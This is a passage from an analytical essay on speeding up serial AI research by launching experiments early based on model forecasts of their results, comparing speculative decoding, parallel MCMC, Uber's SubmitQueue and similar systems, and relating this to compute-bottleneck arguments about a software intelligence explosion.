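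A lab could not use the models' ratings to decide where to hedge, so it would have to assume the models' overall accuracy at every step.

Calibration looks better in machine learning. Zheng and colleagues report that their models' confidence was well calibrated. The MLE-World team sorted the test programs into five groups by the forecaster's confidence, and the predictions matched the real output more often in the more confident groups. The difference may be because *SciPredict* used the models' stated confidence, whereas MLE-World takes its confidence from the probabilities it assigns to different error types, after training on hundreds of thousands of real outcomes.

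A forecaster can become more accurate and still state the wrong probabilities. For example, it might be right 70% of the time when it assigns a probability of 90%, and 50% of the time when it assigns 60%. A lab that records its forecasts and their outcomes can correct this by replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency, as long as those frequencies stay the same.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful for choosing experiments. *U-Calibration* points out that a forecaster who always gives the overall frequency of an event has no calibration error. In the Red Hat project, that would mean giving every edit a 15% chance of success, which would be correct on average but wouldn't help choose which edits to cover.

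Bansal and colleagues report that all five models underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations on average. But a lab sees the forecast first and needs to know what result to expect. This can be calculated from the paper's figures by dividing the R² of 0.49 by the slope of 0.61. When Claude Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of one standard deviation, the real improvement was about 0.8 standard deviations on average. For Kimi K3 it was about 0.6.

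By this measure, the forecasts were too extreme. Any imperfect forecaster appears to underestimate the largest results, because those results are partly luck. A lab that used these forecasts without correcting them would expect too much from promising ideas and start too many follow-up experiments on them.

### Experiments that need not be run

A lab may also skip an experiment whose result it can already forecast. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that this frees compute for experiments with uncertain results.

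In MLE-World's search method, the agent uses the predicted output instead of running the program when the forecaster is confident enough. This cut the time spent on real runs by 30 to 40% in five versions of the method, with about the same quality of final solutions. Any program with a new best predicted score still had to run, so a bad forecast could mislead the search, but the final solution could not rest on a forecast alone.

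*Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI agent a similar choice. The agent checks whether its earlier results are enough to justify pursuing, revising or dropping an idea. If they aren't, it runs a small pilot experiment first. On 25 machine-learning research topics, its work scored 0.674 overall, compared with 0.596 for the best of the other systems. The score measures the quality of the finished research, not how many of the dropped ideas would have worked.

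If a lab skips its more predictable experiments, the remaining ones have a lower p. In the earlier project, where half the results are 99% predictable and half are 81% predictable, skipping the 99% half lowers the ceiling from 10 steps per round to 5.3 for the experiments the lab still runs. Each round also covers about five skipped steps, so total progress stays about the same, and the lab uses about half the compute.

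The danger of skipping experiments with predictable results is that nobody corrects a wrong forecast. A lab that runs them while continuing as if the forecasts were right will find any errors by the end of the round.

In Bansal and colleagues' data, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold increase in regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small, for a classifier that identifies dog breeds. The change was meant to worsen the score, and Claude Opus 5.5 predicted that it would, by 1.29 standard deviations, but the score improved by 1.00. A lab that started follow-up runs based on the forecast before the result was known would waste some of those runs but still learn that the change helped, while a lab that skipped the experiment because it trusted the forecast would miss the improvement.

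Experiments with surprising results are probably the most valuable and the hardest to forecast, and the existing tests contain few new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 solutions that AI researchers submitted in their benchmark. Most adjusted or combined known methods, and none included a component new to the literature. Forecast accuracy on work like this is useful for estimating how much a lab could speed up tuning, but much less useful for estimating how much it could speed up research into a new method.

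### Measuring decision accuracy directly

Researchers could measure p with the same kind of replay that would identify outcome-independent steps. They would hide an experiment's real result and give the agent a forecaster's prediction of it, rather than a different plausible result. The forecast counts as correct if the agent chooses the same next experiment that it ran after seeing the real result.

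To test looking two steps ahead, the researchers would hide both results. The forecaster would predict the first result, the agent would pick an experiment, the forecaster would predict its result, and the agent would pick again. A three-step test would work the same way. If a forecast led the agent to the wrong experiment, the chain would end there, so the researchers would never need results from experiments that weren't run. The test would take many calls to AI models but no new training runs.

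If the forecaster is right 80% of the time at every step, the chain of forecasts should still match the real results 80% of the time after one step, 64% after two and 51% after three. If accuracy falls by five percentage points with each step, the figures are 80%, 60% and 42%. Telling 51% from 42% with reasonable confidence would take about 230 independent chains, and more if many came from the same project.

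The closest evidence suggests that looking further ahead is hard. Zhao and colleagues also asked models to predict the future progress of AI research agents from the first 5 to 20% of their work. For a single agent's run, no method did better than assuming that the agent would never improve on its best score so far. The models tended to predict gains that didn't happen. But predicting an agent's final score is harder than choosing the next experiment, because a forecaster can miss the score by a lot and still get the next two or three decisions right.

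The replay would need a rule for when two experiments count as the same, since a run with a learning rate of 0.0011 is probably a good substitute for one at 0.001. It would also need a baseline that always predicts "no improvement". The projects should be recent enough that the forecaster could not have seen their results during training.

Existing benchmark logs would be a reasonable start for testing forecasts several steps ahead. In TasteVal, each researcher ran experiments one after another on a single GPU, so the logs contain real sequences of decisions. This time, the test should keep the experiments that refer to earlier ones. AI companies' logs would be better because they include larger and messier projects, but few are public.

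## What happens in systems that already compute ahead on guesses

With the forecasts language models can already make, a lab could in theory complete between 2.5 and 5 steps per round on a single chain. Programs that write text, fit statistical models and test new code already work ahead on guesses, which makes it easier to check there whether such gains occur in practice. Engineers have measured the speedups in these programs, and most are smaller than the formulas predict.

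### Guessing the next words of a text

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each token depends on the ones before it, so writing a page takes hundreds of steps in sequence. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, usually between 3 and 12, and the large model checks the whole draft in one pass. For each drafted token, the large model calculates how likely it was to write that token itself, given the text before it. It keeps the tokens before the first one that fails the check, replaces that one with its own, and discards the rest. The rule for accepting tokens gives the text the same statistical distribution as text written by the large model alone.

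Checking the fifth token of a draft is like running the fifth experiment on the assumption that the first four forecasts were right. If each drafted token passes with probability a, and the draft has k tokens, one pass produces on average

(1 - a^(k+1))/(1 - a)

tokens. This is the formula for a single chain of forecasts, with a in place of p and k + 1 in place of d. The extra 1 is there because the large model always supplies one token itself, just as a lab always completes the first experiment of a round. With five drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 80%, each pass produces 3.7 tokens.

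Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias of Google Research published the method in late 2022 and measured speedups of about 2 to 3 times on a model with 11 billion parameters. A few months later, Charlie Chen and colleagues at DeepMind reported speedups of 2 to 2.5 times on a model with 70 billion. The formula counts only the large model's passes, so it leaves out the time the small model spends drafting.

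Wrong guesses add very little time here. Moving a large model's weights from memory to the processor takes up most of each step, so processing several tokens takes about as long as processing one. The extra tokens use arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle.

Later systems draft a tree of possible continuations instead of a single one. SpecInfer (2024) builds the tree with several small models and reached speedups of 1.5 to 3.5 times. Sequoia (2024) calculates which shape of tree should produce the most tokens. EAGLE (2024) drafts from the large model's own internal calculations, and its later versions, which also use trees, reached speedups of 3 to 6.5 times. These ranges come from different models and machines, so they are only a rough guide to which method is best.

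By 2024 speculative decoding was standard in commercial services, including the AI summaries in Google Search. Some later work has been theoretical, such as Pankratov and Alistarh's 2025 proof of how fast any such method can go. The speedups above are all less than sevenfold, even though wrong guesses waste almost nothing and there is endless text to learn from.

### Sampling programs that look several steps ahead

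Markov chain Monte Carlo estimates unknown quantities, such as the parameters of a statistical model, by moving randomly through their possible values. At each step, the program proposes a small random move and calculates how well the new values fit the data. It then accepts or rejects the move, with a probability that depends on how the new fit compares with the old one. The next step starts from the new values if the move was accepted and from the old ones if it was rejected, so each step depends on the outcome of the one before.

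Choosing a random move takes almost no time, but calculating the fit can be slow. Before it has any results, the program can therefore draw its random numbers and work out where it would be after any series of acceptances and rejections, which in effect gives it the entire research tree.

Brockwell (2005), in *Parallel Markov Chain Monte Carlo Simulation by Pre-Fetching*, used full fan-out on this tree. His method uses 2^h processors to look h steps ahead, one for each position the chain could reach. One of them recalculates the fit at the current position, which the program usually knows already, so the method needs only 2^h - 1, the same number as a lab with two outcomes per experiment.

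Brockwell tested the method on a time-series model whose fit took about 8 milliseconds to calculate. Four processors roughly doubled the speed, as the theory predicts. With 8, 16 and more processors, the speed fell increasingly short of the prediction. He attributes this partly to processors running at uneven speeds, since each round lasts as long as its slowest calculation and a larger group is more likely to include a slow processor.

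A lab would have the same problem with runs that take longer than expected. If each one-day run had a 10% chance of needing a second day, a lab that covered five steps with 31 runs and waited for all of them would have a 96% chance of losing a day. If it instead followed the tree as results arrived, only the five runs on the real path could delay it, and the chance would fall to 41%. Brockwell suggests a version of his program that does this and cancels the calculations it no longer needs.

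Other researchers have tried following only one branch. A well-tuned chain rejects about 77% of its moves, so a program can assume that every move will be rejected. This is single-path speculation with p = 0.77, and it completes at most 4.3 steps per round on average. With 16 processors it completes about four, the same as full fan-out, and adding more processors gains almost nothing.

### Forecasts that improve while the work is running

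To do better, a program needs more information than the average rejection rate. Angelino, Kohler and colleagues (2014), in *Accelerating MCMC via Parallel Predictive Prefetching*, got this information from unfinished calculations. They split the data into 100 batches. Each processor worked on one position the chain might reach, added up the fit batch by batch, and reported a running estimate. The program drew its random numbers in advance, so the fit required for the move to succeed was already known.

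A master program turns the running estimates into a probability of acceptance for each move and multiplies the probabilities along each path. It then assigns processors to the positions that the chain is most likely to reach, a strategy called best-first speculation. If a position starts to look unlikely, its processor drops it and moves to a more likely one. Another processor can resume the dropped calculation if the position becomes likely again.

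On a model with a million data points, one processor took 16,674 seconds to complete the first 9,575 steps and 64 processors took 989 seconds. This is a speedup of 16.8 times, compared with the 6 times that full fan-out would give. The program produced exactly the same chain as running one step at a time.

The advantage didn't last. Over all 50,000 steps, including the fast start, the speedup was 5.8 times. From step 24,000 to the end, one processor took 45,522 seconds and 64 took 9,252, a speedup of 4.9 times, which is slightly below the theoretical speedup of full fan-out.

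The difference arises because results become harder to predict as the chain runs. At first, the chain is far from any values that fit the data well, so most moves are clearly better or clearly worse, and a small sample of the data is enough to tell which. Later, most moves fit about as well as the current position, so the program often can't tell whether a move will succeed until it has used nearly all the data and almost finished the calculation.

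### When each speculative step is slow to produce

In Brockwell's problem and the one that Angelino and colleagues studied, proposing a move takes very little compute. Proposals are slow in power sampling, a newer use of the same sampling method. Power sampling improves a language model's answers without further training by favouring answers to which the model assigns higher probability. The program starts with a complete answer, picks a random point in it, has the model rewrite everything after that point, and accepts or rejects the new version. It repeats this many times.

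*PreSTO* (Jiang, Theodoropoulos and Deng, 2026) speeds this up by asking the model for several possible future rewrites in one batch, but some rewrites can't start early. Suppose the first rewrite begins at word 300. If the second begins at word 200, the model can write it immediately, because the first 200 words are the same whether or not the program accepts the first rewrite. If the second begins at word 400 and the program accepts the first, the model has to continue from text that it hasn't written yet, so PreSTO leaves that rewrite for a later batch. A lab has the same difficulty when it wants to fine-tune a model that is still training.

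On a set of coding problems, a batch of up to 20 rewrites completed 4.9 steps on average. But the batch took 18.4 seconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for a single rewrite, because the rewrites shared the same processor. The speedup was 1.44 times. Smaller batches did worse. A batch of up to eight completed 3.6 steps in 16.2 seconds.

That version explored the tree level by level, as in full fan-out, although most of the decisions were nearly certain. For the same model, between 67% and 95% of the branches, depending on the task, had a probability within one percentage point of 0 or 1. The search therefore wasted many rewrites on branches that the program would almost never take. With batches of 10, it also wasted 19% of all rewrites on steps that it couldn't reach because they came after a rewrite that had to wait.

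Jiang and colleagues then added a simple forecast of each decision, based only on how far into the answer the rewrite begins, and used it to choose the rewrites with the highest expected number of completed steps. The simple forecast was enough because a large majority of the decisions went the same way. With up to 20 rewrites, steps per batch rose from 4.9 to 6.5, and the program ran 1.37 times faster than before. Together, the two improvements make it about twice as fast as running one step at a time.

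Across 35 combinations of model and task, the level-by-level version sped up the basic sampler by a median of 1.71 times and was never slower. But labs could also see a gap like the one between 4.9 steps and a speedup of 1.44. The calculations for the 40-experiment project assume that a run takes just as long when the lab starts 20 others beside it, which is true only if each run has its own machines. The parallel labs in *AgentRxiv* did not have their own machines.

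### Testing code before earlier changes have passed

Uber's SubmitQueue works with much longer steps. Thousands of engineers change shared code, and the company wants the code to pass all its tests after every change. Each change therefore has to be tested together with every earlier change that passed. Each round of compiling and testing, called a build, can take from a few minutes to two hours. *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) calculates that if a thousand changes arrived in a day and each took 30 minutes, the last would wait more than 20 days for its turn.

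SubmitQueue starts builds for later changes before the earlier builds finish. Suppose three changes are waiting. The first needs one build. The second has two possible builds, one that includes the first change in case it passes and one that leaves it out in case it fails. The third has four possible builds. Uber needs only three of these seven builds. With n changes there are 2^n - 1 possible builds and only n useful ones, as with two-outcome experiments.

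Uber's system estimates the probability that it will need each build and runs the builds most likely to be needed first. The estimate accounts for changes that pass alone but fail together. Suppose each change has a 90% chance of passing alone, and the first two have a 5% chance of clashing. Uber will need the build of all three changes only if the first passes and the second then passes on top of it, which has a probability of 0.9 × (0.9 - 0.05), or about 77%. As work continues, the system recalculates these probabilities, stops builds that it is now unlikely to need, and starts more likely ones.

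SubmitQueue also looks for outcome-independent steps, which here are changes that can't affect each other. It finds them automatically by checking which parts of the code each change affects. A documentation fix for one service has nothing to do with a new feature in a mobile app, so Uber can test both at once without a build for each combination. In the three-change example, if the second and third changes are unrelated to each other but both might clash with the first, the number of possible builds falls from seven to five.

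The forecasts come from a simple statistical model trained on past changes. It was 97% accurate on changes held back from training, which would correspond to a ceiling of about 33 steps per round on a single chain. That ceiling is probably too high, because some forecasts rest on evidence that arrived after the work began, namely how many of a change's speculative builds had already succeeded or failed. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues report that, with good estimates, the system performs nearly as well as an imaginary one that knows every outcome in advance.

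The number of earlier successful builds was also among the most useful inputs, even though many of those builds combined the wrong set of changes. If the third change passes its tests alongside the second, it will probably pass without the second. A lab could use its discarded runs in the same way. Testing the new training data with the losing optimizer won't show for certain whether the data helps the winning optimizer, but it should improve the forecast.

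Uber also wastes less than a full build's worth of computing when it guesses wrong, because each build skips the steps that earlier builds have already done and reuses the files they produced.

In 2025 Uber reported in *CI at Scale Lean Green and Fast* that it had been running too many speculative builds. The company set a minimum probability below which a build doesn't start. It also began predicting how long each build would take, so that quick changes no longer had to wait behind slow ones. The computing resources it used for testing fell by about 53%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by 37%. These figures don't separate the effects of the two changes, and Uber compared before with after instead of running the two versions side by side. But they are consistent with unlikely builds having taken machines from likely ones. A lab that is short of machines could speed up its research by speculating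 less.

### Planning an experiment on a guess

ASAP, which plans its next training run while the current one is still going, is the closest of these examples to AI research. Its language model estimates a score for each option when choosing which settings to try, so ASAP already has a forecast of the current run's score and plans from that. It keeps the plan if the forecast was within a set percentage of the real score.

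ASAP initially permits forecast errors of up to 30% and adjusts this limit every five rounds. The limit soon tightens to about 10% on average, while the forecasts are typically off by 5 to 8%. The share of forecasts that fall within the limit doesn't show how predictable the results are, because ASAP sets the limit from its own recent errors. If it sets the limit at the 80th percentile of those errors, about 80% of the next forecasts will pass, however accurate they are.

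Guo and colleagues say that the plan based on the forecast matched the one based on the real score in most rounds, which would be a rough measure of decision accuracy. Their detailed evidence is weaker, because it shows only that ASAP tried a similar range of values for each setting with and without guessing, with an overlap of 90 to 95%. Two searches can cover the same range while making different choices at every step. The final results were equally good, though, so small errors in the forecast did little harm.

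ASAP speculates only on planning, so it was just 1.13 times faster on short runs and hardly any faster on long ones. Launching the next run early would save much more time. Suppose 80% of ASAP's early plans turn out to be right, and the lab has a second machine on which to start the next run alongside the current one. Each round would complete 1.8 steps on average, so the 40-experiment project would take about 22 days instead of 40 and use about 44 runs instead of 40. But a wrong guess would waste a whole training run, whereas ASAP only has to repeat some planning.

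### A research system that waits

An automated research system could, in principle, also start the expensive runs early, but *DAGLoop* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this may be harder than it looks. It describes a system in which an AI agent proposes a new machine-learning method, breaks it into separate design decisions, and graphs which decisions depend on which. For example, a method might have a new way of representing the data and a new training objective that uses it. The agent tests the objective by comparing the method with and without it, keeping the new representation in both versions.

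DAGLoop starts work on the objective only after a version of the representation has passed its own test, so it doesn't speculate. It scored 0.646 on average across 36 research tasks, compared with 0.583 for another agent that used the same language model, so this ordering may well be worth the delay.

To save time, the agent could test the objective with its first working version of the representation. But it keeps improving each part until it reaches a limit on the number of attempts, so the early result may apply to a version it no longer uses. Suppose the representation has an 80% chance of passing, but in half of those cases the final version differs from the first. The early test is then valid only 40% of the time, and a lab looking one step ahead would complete an average of 1.4 steps per round instead of 1.8. The lab therefore has to predict which version of a component will pass,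 as well as whether one will.

Karpathy's autoresearch also waits for each result. SkyPilot's version comes closest to starting dependent runs early, since its agent tested combinations of settings before it knew whether each setting helped on its own. Those runs lasted five minutes, so wrong guesses wasted little compute. None of these examples measures what happens when a lab starts day-long training runs based on forecasts.

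### How AI research compares

| System | Time for one step | Possible results | How predictable | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative decoding | a fraction of a second | any token | varies with the text | 2 to 3 times at first, up to 6.5 later |
| Brockwell | 8 milliseconds | 2 | no forecasts | about 2 times with 4 processors |
| Angelino and colleagues | about 1.7 seconds | 2 | easy at first, then hard | 16.8 times with 64 processors, later about 5 |
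| PreSTO | about 5 seconds | 2 | mostly near-certain | 1.4 times, or about 2 with forecasts |
| SubmitQueue | minutes to hours | 2 | 97% accuracy | close to perfect foresight |
| ASAP | 9 seconds to 48 hours | a score | typical error of 5 to 8% | 1.13 times on short runs, almost none on long ones |

Brockwell warned that parallel work is worthwhile only if each task takes much longer than passing messages between processors. A lab whose runs last a day meets this condition, because it can collect and compare results in minutes.

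Long runs give a forecaster fewer results to learn from. A language model can generate thousands of tokens in a few minutes, and Uber processes tens of thousands of code changes a month. A lab that runs day-long experiments one after another gets only about 30 results a month.

In most of these systems, the possible next steps are also set in advance. The sampling programs use random numbers to fix every possible move. At Uber, engineers have already written all the changes in the queue, and a failure only removes one of them. Research is more like ASAP, where somebody has to read the result and come up with a new experiment. To work five steps ahead, a lab must come up with experiments for every branch it covers, based on imagined results.

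The possible results in these systems are known in advance. For example, a move succeeds or fails, and a build passes or doesn't. The systems' speedups therefore don't measure how much a lab would lose when a result calls for an experiment that nobody had planned.

Predictability could change over a research project much as it did for Angelino and colleagues. Early on, many changes have large effects that are easy to forecast. Later, the remaining improvements are small, and choosing the better of two ideas is close to guessing at random. Tuning might become easier to predict in one respect, though, because once a training script is good, a lab can usually assume that the next edit will fail.

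The share of speculative work that proves useful is fairly similar across fields. Angelino and colleagues' 64 processors did the work of about 17 (26%) in the early stage and about 5 (8%) later on. In PreSTO's level-by-level version, about a quarter of a full batch of 20 was useful. A lab with 31 machines and forecasts that are right 80% of the time would use the results of about 6.6 of its 31 runs (21%).

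A discarded training run uses far more compute than a rejected token. A rejected token uses a tiny fraction of a second on a chip that was already busy with the same request, while a one-day run on 1,000 GPUs uses 24,000 GPU-hours, or $48,000 at $2 an hour. If a lab ends up using one run in five, it spends another $192,000 on discarded runs for each one it keeps. Those runs still have some value, because a training run with the wrong settings shows how those settings perform, whereas a rejected token has no further use.

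## Whether the extra runs are better spent on other projects

If a lab starts 22 runs for one project each morning and has other experiments worth running, every run it discards takes the place of one of them. How far ahead the lab should work therefore depends on what else it could run on its machines, as well as on how good its forecasts are.

Suppose a speculative run has a cumulative probability P of being needed. Let V be what the lab gains if the run saves the project a round, and U the value of the best unrelated run it could start instead. The lab should start the speculative run if

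P × V > U

If each forecast is right 70% of the time, a run two steps ahead has a 49% chance of being needed, because both forecasts must be right. Starting it makes sense only if saving a day is worth at least about twice as much as the best unrelated run.

V includes the value of machine time freed later. If the lab turns out to need a speculative run, doing it today means not having to do it tomorrow, which frees a machine for an unrelated run worth about U. So even if the saved day itself is worth only U, V is twice U, and the lab should start any speculative run that it is more than 50% likely to need.

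A saved day can be worth nothing if the lab doesn't need the results yet. If the optimizer project feeds into a large training run scheduled to start on 1 March, finishing on 10 February instead of 20 February gains the lab very little. If the large run starts as soon as the project ends, each day saved lets it start a day earlier.

### A lab with 1,000 runs a day

Suppose a lab can do 1,000 day-long runs at a time and has plenty of projects, each a serial chain of 40 experiments. It could give each of 1,000 projects one run a day, with no speculation, or concentrate on fewer projects and work ahead on each. The formulas for single-path and best-first speculation give the number of useful runs.

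| Runs per project each day | Projects at once | Decision accuracy | Useful runs per day | Speed of each project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | any | 1,000 | 1 times |
| 2 | 500 | 0.9 | 950 | 1.9 times |
| 4 | 250 | 0.9 | 860 | 3.4 times |
| 22 | 45 | 0.9 | 406 | 9.0 times |
| 2 | 500 | 0.7 | 850 | 1.7 times |
| 7 | 142 | 0.7 | 466 | 3.3 times |

With 22 runs per project, the lab gives up almost 600 useful experiments a day to speed up 45 projects ninefold. By the rule above, this makes sense if saving a day on one of those projects is worth nine or ten times as much as the best unrelated run. A day-long run on 1,000 GPUs costs about $48,000, and a sensible lab would only do unrelated runs worth at least that much, so a saved day would have to be worth at least $440,000. For the lab with seven runs per project and 70% accuracy, a saved day would have to be worth about five unrelated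 runs.

Working a few steps ahead can be a good idea even if no project is urgent. Suppose the lab has 1,000 equally valuable projects and wants the average completion time to be as short as possible. Without speculation, they all finish on day 40. With two runs per project and 90% accuracy, the first 500 finish after about 21 days and the other 500 after about 43, so the average is 32 days. Four runs per project bring the average down to about 30 days. With 22 runs per project, it rises to more than 45 days, because most projects wait weeks for their turn.

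At 70% accuracy, looking one step ahead still brings the average down to about 36 days. At 50% accuracy it gains nothing.

These figures assume that the 1,000th project is as good as the first. In practice, a lab would rank its projects, and the ones near the bottom might be hardly worth running. The lab would lose little by taking machines from those projects, so it should use the machines to work further ahead on its best ones. Speculation therefore helps most when a lab has many machines and few good ideas.

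Some automated research systems use all their spare capacity to work on more research threads. *Agon* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write proposals, run experiments and draft papers on as many threads at once as the compute allows. The main difficulty is then deciding which threads to advance and which to stop. Such a system could compare a speculative run on one thread with an ordinary run on another in the same way, if it had usable estimates of P and V.

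### If compute is the limit

The same choice comes up in the debate about how fast AI research could go once AI systems do all of it. Some researchers think AI could improve its own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware, which they call a software intelligence explosion. The strongest objection is that experiments need compute, so progress would soon hit a limit no matter how many AI systems worked on the research.

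Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, examines this objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). He uses a standard formula from economics, in which L is the amount of thinking, K is the amount of compute, and both equal 1 today:

pace of progress = (0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5 × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, each input limits the other, so with compute fixed, even unlimited thinking can speed up progress by at most a factor of 2^(-1/ρ). The table's ceilings are Davidson's, apart from small rounding differences, and the middle column follows from the same formula.

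| ρ | Speedup with 1,000 times the thinking | Speedup with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| -1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| -0.4 | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| -0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| -0.15 | 13 times | 102 times |
| 0 | 32 times | no ceiling |

Epoch AI had used a ρ of -0.4, from a study of American factories, to argue that a software intelligence explosion would soon fizzle out. Davidson thinks AI research is more flexible than a factory. Economists' estimates come from adding workers, whereas AI systems doing research would also get smarter and think faster. He also asked human AI researchers what could be done with abundant thinking, such as designing better experiments and stopping bad ones early, and finds a ceiling below about 30 hard to believe. He therefore puts ρ between -0.2 and 0.

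He gives a 10 to 40% chance that software improvements alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 in less than a year. He calls these numbers very tentative, and the formula is a weak basis for more precise ones because economists fitted it to cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, and here it is extrapolated over many factors of ten.

Speculation makes a compute limit worse. In Davidson's formula, the ceiling is proportional to K. If K is the number of useful experiments and every project uses chains of 22 runs at 90% accuracy, only 41% of the runs are useful, so the ceiling drops from 32 to about 13.

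Waiting for results sets a different limit on the speedup, and speculation can raise it. In the 40-experiment project where human researchers think for a day before each run, infinitely fast thinking gives only a twofold speedup, from 80 days to 40. The formula gives the same result for ρ = -1 if L and K stand for the speed of thinking and the speed of the runs. Adding machines without speculating wouldn't help. But if the fast-thinking researchers speculated with 22 runs a day and 90% accuracy, they would finish in about 5.2 days, 15 times faster than the human team.

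### More efficient experiments

Davidson's most interesting reply to the compute objection is that a lab needs experiments rather than compute itself, and algorithms that are twice as efficient let it run twice as many experiments on the same machines. But in a serial chain of experiments, doubling the number of runs adds only about two steps per round at 90% prediction accuracy.

The lab could use the efficiency gain to shorten each run instead. A training run that needs half the compute takes half as long on the same chips. Such speedups can add up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set error on eight GPUs, contestants have cut the time from 45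 minutes in June 2024 to under three minutes. That is a bigger speedup than the 22-run chain achieves, and it uses less compute instead of more.

Efficiency gains make room for extra runs only if labs keep their experiments the same size, but labs have mostly used the gains to train larger models. Whether they could keep experiments small instead depends on how well small experiments predict results at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past improvements helped large models much more than small ones. If that continues, the useful experiments will be large, so a lab can run only a few at once and each speculative run will displace something important.

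Davidson replies that training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute over the past ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments fell, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a fair point against the idea that only near-frontier experiments matter, but it doesn't show that small experiments are enough, since researchers may have needed both.

### Companies that think 50 times slower or faster

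People who expect a large speedup sometimes argue by comparing imaginary companies. A normal company has 4,000 researchers, a year to work, and 10 million H100s, a common type of AI chip. A slow company has 800 less capable researchers and only a week, but it has 500 million H100s, so its total compute is the same. If the slow company would achieve much less in its week than the normal company does in its year, then slower thinking must hurt a lot, and by symmetry faster thinking should help a lot. An automated company with 200,000 excellent AI researchers who think 50 times faster would have roughly the same advantage over the normal company as the normal company has over the slow one. They conclude that the speedup would be at least ten times, with a best guess of about 20.

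To keep the comparison fair, it tells readers to imagine that the slow company's chips run 50 times faster, so that a run that takes the normal company a day uses the same share of the slow company's week as of the normal company's year. It is simpler to give all three companies a year and the same run times, so that only their speed of thinking differs.

In a serial chain of experiments, making researchers think 50 times slower changes the pace much more than making them think 50 times faster. Suppose each run takes a day and a normal researcher needs a day of thinking before it. A company of normal researchers completes 182 steps in a year. Slow researchers need 50 days of thinking before each run, so they complete about 7 steps, or about 1/25 as many. Fast researchers need 29 minutes, so they complete 358, about twice as many as normal researchers.

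The argument allows for this kind of exception, but it requires anyone who expects a small speedup to explain why today's balance between thinking and everything else should be special. For a serial chain, the explanation is that thinking and running already take similar amounts of time, so removing one of them can at most halve the total. If thinking took 19 days for every day of running, removing the thinking would make the chain at most 20 times faster.

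Speculation could make up some of the difference. On a single chain with enough machines, the automated company would be ten times faster than the normal one if its forecasts were right about 80% of the time, and 20 times faster if they were right about 90%. Language models tested in 2026 on related forecasting tasks would mostly be right between 60 and 82% of the time. Research with many steps that don't depend on earlier results could reach the same speeds with less accurate forecasts.

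### Trammell's three cases

A lab can use only so much research effort at once, and Trammell considers how this ceiling grows. He calls whatever sets the ceiling *parallelization technology*, which includes simulators that allow parallel testing and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. As AI improves, both the amount of research effort and the ceiling rise, and he distinguishes three cases.

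If the limit rises at least as fast as research effort, it never constrains research, and the usual models of an intelligence explosion still apply. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology being improved, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to keep progress growing exponentially, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate won't keep rising.

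Speculation is a parallelization technology in this sense, since it lets a lab use more machines on the same chain of experiments. But if forecast accuracy stays the same, each doubling of machines adds a fixed number of steps per round. The limit then rises ever more slowly relative to research effort, so speculation alone would never produce the first case. At the accuracy measured in 2026, it would give a one-off speedup of about 2.5 to 5 times on a single chain.

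Improving forecasts could do more, because each halving of the error rate doubles the ceiling for a single chain. If errors halved every time research effort doubled, the ceiling would keep up with effort. That seems unlikely to last, because noise and unlisted results make even the best forecaster wrong sometimes.

More AI researchers may not improve the forecasts much either. Trammell notes that copies of the same model have highly correlated biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. A hundred copies of one forecaster would probably make many of the same mistakes. Trammell expects that developers could eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones, which would help with both forecasting and new ideas.

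The first case also covers more than serial chains. An automated lab could find new research directions as fast as it gains researchers. It would then have plenty of parallel work and little reason to run experiments before earlier results are known.

### What is known about labs in 2026

If labs are short of compute, U is high and speculation should be rare. If they are mostly waiting for results, speculation could be valuable. The public evidence doesn't settle which case is closer to the truth.

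Forethought's interviews from 2024 gave some evidence for both. More recent information comes mainly from the companies themselves. Chan and colleagues cite a September 2026 report in which Anthropic said that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1% in March. A chart in OpenAI's September report (reproduced in Willison, 2026) shows that the median researcher's spending on coding agents there rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August.

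These numbers measure how much thinking AI does. We can learn little from them about how long experiments take, but they do suggest that the balance is shifting. At $2 an hour per GPU, $600 a day would rent about 12 GPUs around the clock that could have been running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, and nobody outside the company knows what it is now. As AI agents propose more experiments and use more of the machines themselves, a lab is likely to have more good unrelated runs waiting, which would make speculation less attractive.

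Cunningham and colleagues also collect estimates of how labs divide their spending. One estimate is that about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other runs that never became part of a product. Labs evidently have a lot of compute they could move from one experiment to another. Attempts to measure how well researchers and compute can replace each other have been inconclusive, so ρ in Davidson's formula is still a guess.

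Cunningham and colleagues' main calculation tests whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human researchers or training compute. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. For that to happen, the best available estimates imply that each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Anthropic's staff estimated the speedup from using Claude at about four times by spring 2026. That is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point is rising.

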